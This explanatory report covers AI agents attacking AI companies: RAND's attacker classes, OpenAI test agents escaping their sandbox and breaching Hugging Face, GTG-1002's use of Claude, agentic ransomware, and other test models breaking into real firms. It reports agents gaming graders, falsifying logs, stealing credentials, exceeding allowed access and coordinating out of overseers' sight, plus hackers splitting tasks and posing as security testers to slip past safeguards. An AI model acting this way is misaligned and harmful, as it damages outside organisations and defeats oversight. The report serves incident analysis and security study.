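# State-level cyberattacks by AI systems on AI companies: capability, exposure, security duties and geopolitics

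## What would count as a state-level attack by AI on an AI company?

A cyberattack by AI is an intrusion into computer networks in which AI systems do much or all of the work that human hackers used to do. AI companies are unusual among possible victims because they own the most capable models and run the tests in which those models practise hacking. In July 2026, two models under test at OpenAI left their testing environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the incident "unprecedented". Whether such an attack compares with what a government's hackers can do depends on the meaning of "state-level", a term people use in several ways.

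### Frontier developers and AI agents

The most valuable targets are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard work on their security, defines a model as "frontier" if nothing clearly better existed when it was built. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who had the weights and the model's design could run the model without paying for training. The thief would need only computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

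An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of research on agents that can hack, also includes memory among these connections, because an agent needs a record of what it has already tried during a long task. A chatbot can explain a flaw in a program, but an agent can try to exploit it, read the error message and try something else.

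### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker begins by studying the target and finding a way in, such as a stolen password, a deceived employee, a program missing the latest fix, or a zero-day (a software flaw that attackers use before those who could fix it know about it). The first machine the attacker reaches often holds nothing of interest, so they try to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator or another account with wider access, and use them to move through the network to the machines they are targeting. There they copy data out (exfiltration), change it or destroy it. The attacker must also stay hidden at every stage, which may be the hardest task in a long operation.

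According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the system that processed it, raised their privileges and stole credentials for cloud services and other internal systems, all within a weekend.

Specialists call the whole sequence a "kill chain". One successful step seldom achieves much by itself. RAND listed 38 methods of attack that could help someone steal model weights, and asked experts how feasible each was for different attackers. It told them to count a method as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Taking over a company device that had no useful permissions did not count.

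### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an imaginary team and covers operations about as capable as that team or somewhat less so. Each of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the protection that would stop attacks in the class of the same number.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Matching security level |
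|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with few resources and good access | SL3: likely stops them |
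| OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The resources of a state, with access built up over decades | SL5: might plausibly stop most |

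The names of the classes are only examples, and RAND says that the definitions override them. The classes are points on a continuum. RAND says that SL1 to SL4 "likely" work, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim that it works.

The OC3 team puts in a few person-years of work, the OC4 team a hundred and the OC5 team several thousand. The OC4 budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would barely cover salaries, so it makes sense only if the tools, servers and access already exist. RAND says that state attackers in general maintain their capabilities and use them repeatedly, so one more operation costs them far less than starting from scratch. RAND estimates that the top countries can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but attempt only a handful at OC5.

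These definitions date from 2024, and RAND has not changed them in substance. A revision in June 2024 corrected formatting, added acknowledgments and made one addition to an appendix. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. It reprints the attacker classes and security levels unchanged and raises the number of attack methods to 44. It also introduces separate labels for the levels that protect weights ("WSL") and methods ("ISL"), because a company might reasonably guard one more heavily than the other.

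Other papers use the 2024 scale as common vocabulary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still cites the five classes, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, adopts the OC5 attacker almost unchanged. Companies use the scale more loosely, and one that names an SL number has not necessarily adopted what RAND lists under it. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels and explains that it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures.

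### What "state-level" can mean

In the strict sense, a state-level operation is one at OC4 or OC5. Only eight of RAND's original 38 attack methods were feasible for those two classes but not for the three below them. The experts agreed much less about what the upper two classes could do than about the lower three. This is unsurprising, since many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

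RAND ranks attackers in classes, each able to do everything the classes below it can. RAND acknowledges that this simplifies how attackers differ in funding, skill, staff and prior access. The simplification is a bigger problem for AI attackers, because agents can multiply one of these without changing the others. It helps to assess an operation's scale, technical skill, secrecy and access to things outside the network separately.

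States have long had the advantage in scale. RAND cites 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011 alone, and a 2023 statement by the director of the FBI that implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. AI agents make it easy to attack in large numbers. In the Hugging Face case, according to the security company Malwarebytes, outside investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Operating at this scale no longer requires a skilled operator either. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available program that lets AI models carry out intrusions. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that ARTEX allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to attack several targets at once.

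Google's threat analysts studied several AI attack tools and concluded that they "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) also describes conspicuous traces. Operators can be careless too. Google found one automated attack system on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet. Skilled state intruders, by contrast, often stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. This comparison is biased, however, because Google can describe only the operations it found, and its sample would not include a quiet attack by AI. Its analysts also expect the tools to become stealthier.

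Technical skill is harder to judge, partly because victims and commentators overuse the word "sophisticated". The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* describes how the phrase "sophisticated cyber attack" spread to intrusions of every kind. The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations* attributes this partly to victims, who may hope for a larger insurance payment, and to security firms, which have to compete for attention. Outsiders often lack the forensic data to check such claims. RAND's standard for OC5 requires expertise years ahead of anything public. The system that Google found on the exposed server did something more modest. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, worked out what the flaw had been, and attacked sites that had not yet installed the fix. Doing this without a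 person is new, but the software's makers had already repaired the flaws it used.

A state operation can also gain access by means other than the network. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion, placing a recruit in a job at the target, tapping communications and armed break-in. As with the other attributes of a state operation, an attacker can have this one without the rest. A disgruntled researcher with no hacking skill may be able to copy material that even a large team of outsiders could not reach, which is why RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside professional gangs. Some physical tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer.

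A state can therefore carry out an attack that is not state-level. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* relays a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The group breached many targets, but it used a tool that anybody could download. Skill is also weak evidence that a state was responsible. Guitton and Korzak (2013) warned in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that the sophistication of an attack may not be enough to establish where it came from. However, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, correctly suspected a frontier developer, and Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that the agent's sophistication was the reason.

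The fairest way to place an AI attack on RAND's scale, which counts people and months, is RAND's own test of resemblance, which is to work out what human team would have been needed to get the same result with the same chance of remaining undetected. Counting agents is misleading, because seven hundred agents look like an OC5 workforce but many may have repeated one another's work. Time is also misleading. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* repeats a claim, made to Bloomberg by unnamed sources, that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. RAND describes OC2 as several weeks of one capable person's work, but the claim leaves out how good the human hacker would have to be. The attack's place on the scale also depends on the victim's defences. RAND's experts rated attackers against an average technology company with only basic protection,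 and success against such a company reveals little about how the same attacker would fare against SL4 defences.

### Who chose the target

Responsibility is a different question from capability. Three cases need separate treatment because they differ in who chose the company as the target.

In the first case, a state decides to attack and uses AI to do it. Vapor Panda's campaign belongs here if CrowdStrike is right about who was behind it. According to Google, another group linked to China was building an automated system for its own use, probably for espionage. Attacks with that system would also belong here.

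In the second case, a company uses its AI to attack a competitor. Someone with authority at the company, or an employee acting for its benefit, chooses the target and directs the agents. RAND's OC3 class covers the human version of this, since it includes industrial espionage organisations.

In the third case, the AI system itself selects the victim while pursuing a task that did not require attacking it. On the evidence so far, Hugging Face is an example. OpenAI's staff had set the models a hacking test and deliberately switched off their safeguards, but nobody chose Hugging Face as the target. Delangue said after talks with OpenAI that he saw "no malicious intent" on its part. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of a company as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft does not yet include measures specific to it.

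The word "autonomous" blurs these cases because it describes how an attack ran, not who wanted it. The system on the exposed server found and exploited flaws with no person involved, but a person had built it for that purpose. Its settings included a note in Russian that the access keys were for automatic exploitation, and its victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites. It was a tool, whether a criminal or a government was using it. Criminals fall outside the three cases, but a state or a rival company could do most of what criminals can do with AI.

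During an attack, the victim may be unable to tell whether an AI is acting on its own or for people. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had concluded that the agent acted without human direction. Even so, Delangue assumed that people had started the attack, telling Fortune (2026) that his team had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop".

### Which companies are rivals

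The second case also requires deciding which companies are rivals. Frontier developers that sell access to similar models plainly are. So are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because customers who run them may stop paying for other models. Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose GLM-5.2 model Hugging Face used in its defence, is therefore a rival to OpenAI. Chip makers, cloud providers and firms that supply training data are mostly suppliers. An attacker might well go through them to reach a developer, but they are rivals only if they also train competing models, as Google does.

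Hugging Face is a partial rival to OpenAI, competing with it to the extent that developers use the models Hugging Face hosts instead of OpenAI's. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* describes it as a much smaller company that runs a popular site for open-source AI research. Its main business is hosting other people's models and datasets. Researchers at competing companies also use the site, so a break-in could expose the property of many firms at once, whether or not the attacker meant to harm Hugging Face itself.

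## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get material from tests of how well AI models can hack, which is included in the datasets there. The agents were taking one of these tests, ExploitGym, at the time. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions warn that an agent fails if it gets the flag any other way.

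The two models under test were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI kept for internal experiments and never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off both models' safety filters to measure their full capabilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access to its records after the incident.

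OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Flaws in that service gave the agents a way out.

### Warnings in May and June

The first signs appeared during training, two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet on 8 May using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and at one point it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a file, left a note on the service asking for someone to upload it. Agents that found such notes added their own, and over time the service became an unplanned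 message board.

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission more than six weeks before the July break-in. On 13 May, one agent inferred that a missing file might have come from Hugging Face and searched the site with credentials that a user had accidentally exposed online. On 26 May, agents with internet access found six exposed credentials and used them to create a repository on the site and run a small program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

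OpenAI missed several chances to step in. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package service, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the alarm to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The activity continued until late on 4 July, when it overloaded the service and brought it down.

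That failure led to a fuller investigation, which found that the agents had set up an unauthorised account for themselves, so responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's later release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

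According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The company had fixed a software flaw but had not dealt with the behaviour that exposed it. Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the board. Agents running on that model soon found a new way to set up a message board.

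### The break-in

Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours earlier. That evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Other agents found the message and replied, and 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages within three hours.

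The agents soon organised themselves, giving one another jobs, setting up mailboxes and agreeing on who could change shared files. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own results. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. Coordination sometimes broke down. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

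The attack on Hugging Face began on this board. On 10 July an agent found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them. OpenAI counts 14 of these, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Some agents first requested access to private datasets, and a few received it. Early the next morning, the agent that had found the credentials discovered a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, raising the share of agents on the board that took part from about 20% to over 90%. At 16:07 UTC that day, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time.

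Three organisations have published figures on the size of the attack. Hugging Face published its figures in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a timeline released on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces the daily counts from that timeline.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents | Agents that used the main message board from 8 to 13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
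| Over 70,000 messages and files | Posts on that board in the same period | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 agents | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 17,600 actions | Attacker actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct, 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, via noze |
| 41 workers | Parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system on which agents ran commands | OpenAI |
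| Under 13 hours | Time from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines) | OpenAI |

The 17,600 actions include preparation, since nearly 5,000 of them date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Another 7,677 date from 11 July. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face as blaming "an autonomous AI agent" that spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. The duration fits OpenAI's timeline, but OpenAI's records show hundreds of agents sharing tools and stolen credentials. Hugging Face saw the attack only from its own side, where many agents could easily look like one intruder.

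The attack then weakened, largely for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face's daily counts also fell by about half from 11 to 12 July. Late on 12 July, the remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network and copied source code from it within two hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

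### What the agents took

OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts, databases, private network and internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys to outside services. They took CyberGym files of up to 731 megabytes from users' private datasets. CyberGym is a hacking test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

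Hugging Face's account of the damage became more specific over time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It did not mention source code, and the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. In a later, longer timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company concluded that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the two hacking tests. The only customer records they had read were technical data about searches.

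Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models, datasets or software packages. Such tampering would have been more serious than the theft of a few test files, because developers download what the site hosts and run it on their own machines. The agents came closest to tampering on 13 July, when one changed a private code repository and proposed adding its change to the main version. Wijk and colleagues note that it gave the change a false, harmless-sounding description. The proposal set off an automatic process that ran a small piece of the agent's code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service.

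Some private data ended up in public. The agents used public datasets on Hugging Face to pass stolen material to one another. They encrypted one of the CyberGym archives before uploading it, but in another case an agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

The attack had other outside victims besides Hugging Face. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running CyberGym on a server that the customer had left open without a login. The agents took over this server and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored stolen data and attack tools in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no harm to that company's own systems, and Modal says its platform remained secure.

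### Disclosure and investigation

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on. Its staff had done much of the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model, after the safety filters of commercial models blocked their requests. OpenAI got in touch the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

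On 19 July, OpenAI's agents in new test runs broke into the company's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. These agents regained administrator rights over the package service using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff began stopping the tests that day.

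OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its role the next day. It took the company a week after the break-in ended to realise that its own agents were responsible, and the alarm that led to the discovery was about a different attack. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

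OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the METR and Redwood investigation. The accounts are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI also supplied the records that METR and Redwood used and had the right to remove non-public information from their findings. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from cuts they point out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. To check whether the records were complete, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

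The investigators' remit covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's report was accurate.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. For example, its summary of the false description on the code change did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents and may exaggerate how well the agents cooperated.

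### Why the agents attacked

The main evidence for the agents' motives is their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It shows that many agents started looking for ways to cheat because they had concluded that their task was impossible. They were often right. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

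An unsolved task may still have a solution. But according to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which is a larger share than remains unsolved. If both figures are right, models have passed some of these broken tasks by other means.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which made its agents less likely to give up harmlessly when a task was impossible. OpenAI also gave some agents a much larger reasoning budget than its customers get, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

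Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden original and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights over its environment, used them to change the time and was again rewarded. Such rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating and attempts to break into surrounding systems had both become more common during training. Unauthorised communication between agents had not become more common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. This account of training comes only from OpenAI, since the outside investigators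 did not examine training.

The test set-up probably made the agents more likely to attack. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Those results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the experiments after it knew what had gone wrong.

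Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in after they found the message board and received requests from other agents. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the improvised board.

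OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. By the time of the break-in, agents on the board no longer needed the flags. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates the flag for any task. They did not use this method because they had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw.

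The agents therefore looked for a way to make a stolen flag look legitimate. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, while others tried to falsify their records or tamper with the scoring. They looked to Hugging Face for records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. One coordinator also looked into whether Hugging Face's servers ran the target programs, which would have let the agents swap them there. It seems to have dropped the idea when other agents found no evidence that the servers did so.

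The investigators' explanation fits the organised attack better, because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags went to so much trouble. The files they took do not show which explanation is right, since test material from Hugging Face could have contained solutions, clues about the scoring, or both. OpenAI's explanation also fits some of the earlier activity, such as the requests for published test material that agents posted on 8 July. With about 700 agents involved, some may well have been looking for answers while others studied the scorer.

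An agent seeking only answers can stop once it has them, but one trying to fool a scorer has a reason to falsify evidence. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. In these cases the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples they found were small trials.

OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded the false output. A person who relied on such a log would still have been wrong about what the agent had done. The two reports agree that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and that there was little or no sign of them trying to deceive people.

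OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. The agents did get into Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents never discovered a general way past the scorer during the period they studied. The agents did not need one, because OpenAI had no check on how they obtained their flags. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

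## Who else has attacked with AI, and on whose orders?

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but between September 2025 and October 2026, a state's hackers and at least one criminal used AI models against victims they had chosen. In the same period, several more models under test went beyond an exercise and entered a real organisation's systems.

### A state's hackers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did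 not name the victims, so it is unclear whether any was an AI company.

The hackers wrote a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to copies of Claude. A job such as checking whether a password worked looked innocent on its own. The hackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The copies mapped networks, wrote and tested code to exploit the flaws they found, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Nearly all the hacking tools they used were freely available.

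People chose the targets. They also had to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the systems behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

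There are good reasons to doubt that the campaign was as autonomous as this percentage suggests. Anthropic based it on request volumes and patterns of activity but did not publish the calculation. It could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so the estimate would miss any work they did elsewhere. Anthropic does not say whether the estimate includes writing the program that ran the attacks. Claude also made things up, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

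Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's report contains no server addresses, malware samples or other traces that security researchers usually share, and it does not give the evidence that China was responsible. Anthropic also sells AI, which the report recommends for defence.

The campaign's speed is harder to dispute. At its peak, it sent Claude several requests per second, a rate no human team could have sustained by typing. The hackers had automated most of the work of an intrusion but still decided whom to attack and what to steal. Vapor Panda could download ARTEX instead of building its own attack program, as GTG-1002 had to.

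### A criminal with an agent

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described what it believes is the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand money to restore it. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) is titled after its name for the unknown operator behind the attack.

The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Langflow servers attract thieves because they often hold keys to AI services and cloud accounts, and the agent searched for these first. It then moved to its real target, a database server, where it logged in with an administrator password whose source Clark cannot trace. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

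Paying would not have helped the victim, because the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it. The agent also wrote in its code that it had copied the data to another server before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of this.

Clark's main evidence that a model was in control is how the attacker wrote and corrected its code. The code was full of comments explaining why the agent was attacking each database, which people seldom write in scripts they will use once. When a login failed, the agent tested two possible causes, found the fault and issued a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It also acted on text in ordinary language it found on a server, which a conventional scanning program would not have understood.

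Another possible clue is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is a standard example from technical documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a live wallet, and Clark cannot rule out that the operator controls it.

A person still played a large part in the attack. Clark told CyberScoop that someone had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). The administrator password probably came from an earlier break-in. Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, similarly objects in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) that a human was directing the model and looked distinctly unskilled. Clark would probably accept both points, since he argues that ransomware no longer takes much skill.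 Sysdig found no link to a state or to any known ransomware group.

The operator soon came back with a tool aimed at AI developers. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes new ransomware that looks for about 180 file types, including the common formats for model weights and training data. When the agent could not download the ransomware in the usual way, it wrote and corrected scripts until it found another way, which took less than six minutes. The new version also fixed the earlier mistake with the key, so the operator could now offer victims something in return for paying.

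Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000. However, The Hacker News (2026) points out that the evidence shows an attempt at encryption but not how many files the victim lost. The victim may have lost none. The agent returned to the same Langflow server, and Clark's first report refers to "planted" text and a file saved "inside the jail". This wording suggests the server was a decoy for recording attackers, although Clark does not say so.

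### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 test runs and describes them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was meanwhile dealing with an incident in its own tests, which it disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026).

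Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its AI models on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports another Anthropic case that came to light in September. Google confirmed the same month that Gemini had broken into three companies. Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such accidents on his blog, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the Google case.

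| Model and tester | Fault in the set-up | Known harm | Did the model stop? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | The test environment was open to the internet | It gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information | It tried to give up when it could not reach its target | SecurityWeek |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Open internet access; the fictional target shared a name with a real website | It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | No, although it recognised that the target was real | Anthropic |
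| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | Open internet access | Its malicious software ran on 15 systems, and it used credentials stolen from a security company | No, it decided that it was in a simulation | Anthropic |
| Internal research model, Anthropic | Open internet access | It broke into one company's web application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark 1.1, Meta | Open internet access | It changed a company's internal systems, according to an unnamed source | Unknown | Mann |
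| Gemini, Google | The test allowed access to real companies | It entered protected systems at three companies; Google says it did no harm | Yes, in all three cases | Willison |
| Mostly Claude Mythos 5, AISI | Deliberate internet access; faulty instructions in some runs | AISI found none | No, staff ended the runs | AISI |

In these tests, people had told the models to attack fictional targets or practice networks. A model that broke into a real company might therefore have been following orders but attacking the wrong target. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, knew that the environment was connected to the internet.

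That explains how the attacks began better than why some continued. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In all four it realised that the company was real but did not stop, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

Mythos 5 found instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It failed to get money to buy a number, then found an email provider that did not require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company that was checking new packages for malware, and the model used credentials it stole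 there to get further into the company's systems.

Early in this run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections and took a system date in 2026 as proof that the environment was staged.

Anthropic at first described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In a harsher assessment in September, it identified two recurring problems: the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It was most worried about Mythos 5. Anthropic missed the fourth case, from January 2026, in its first search, which relied on an AI agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine,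 the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

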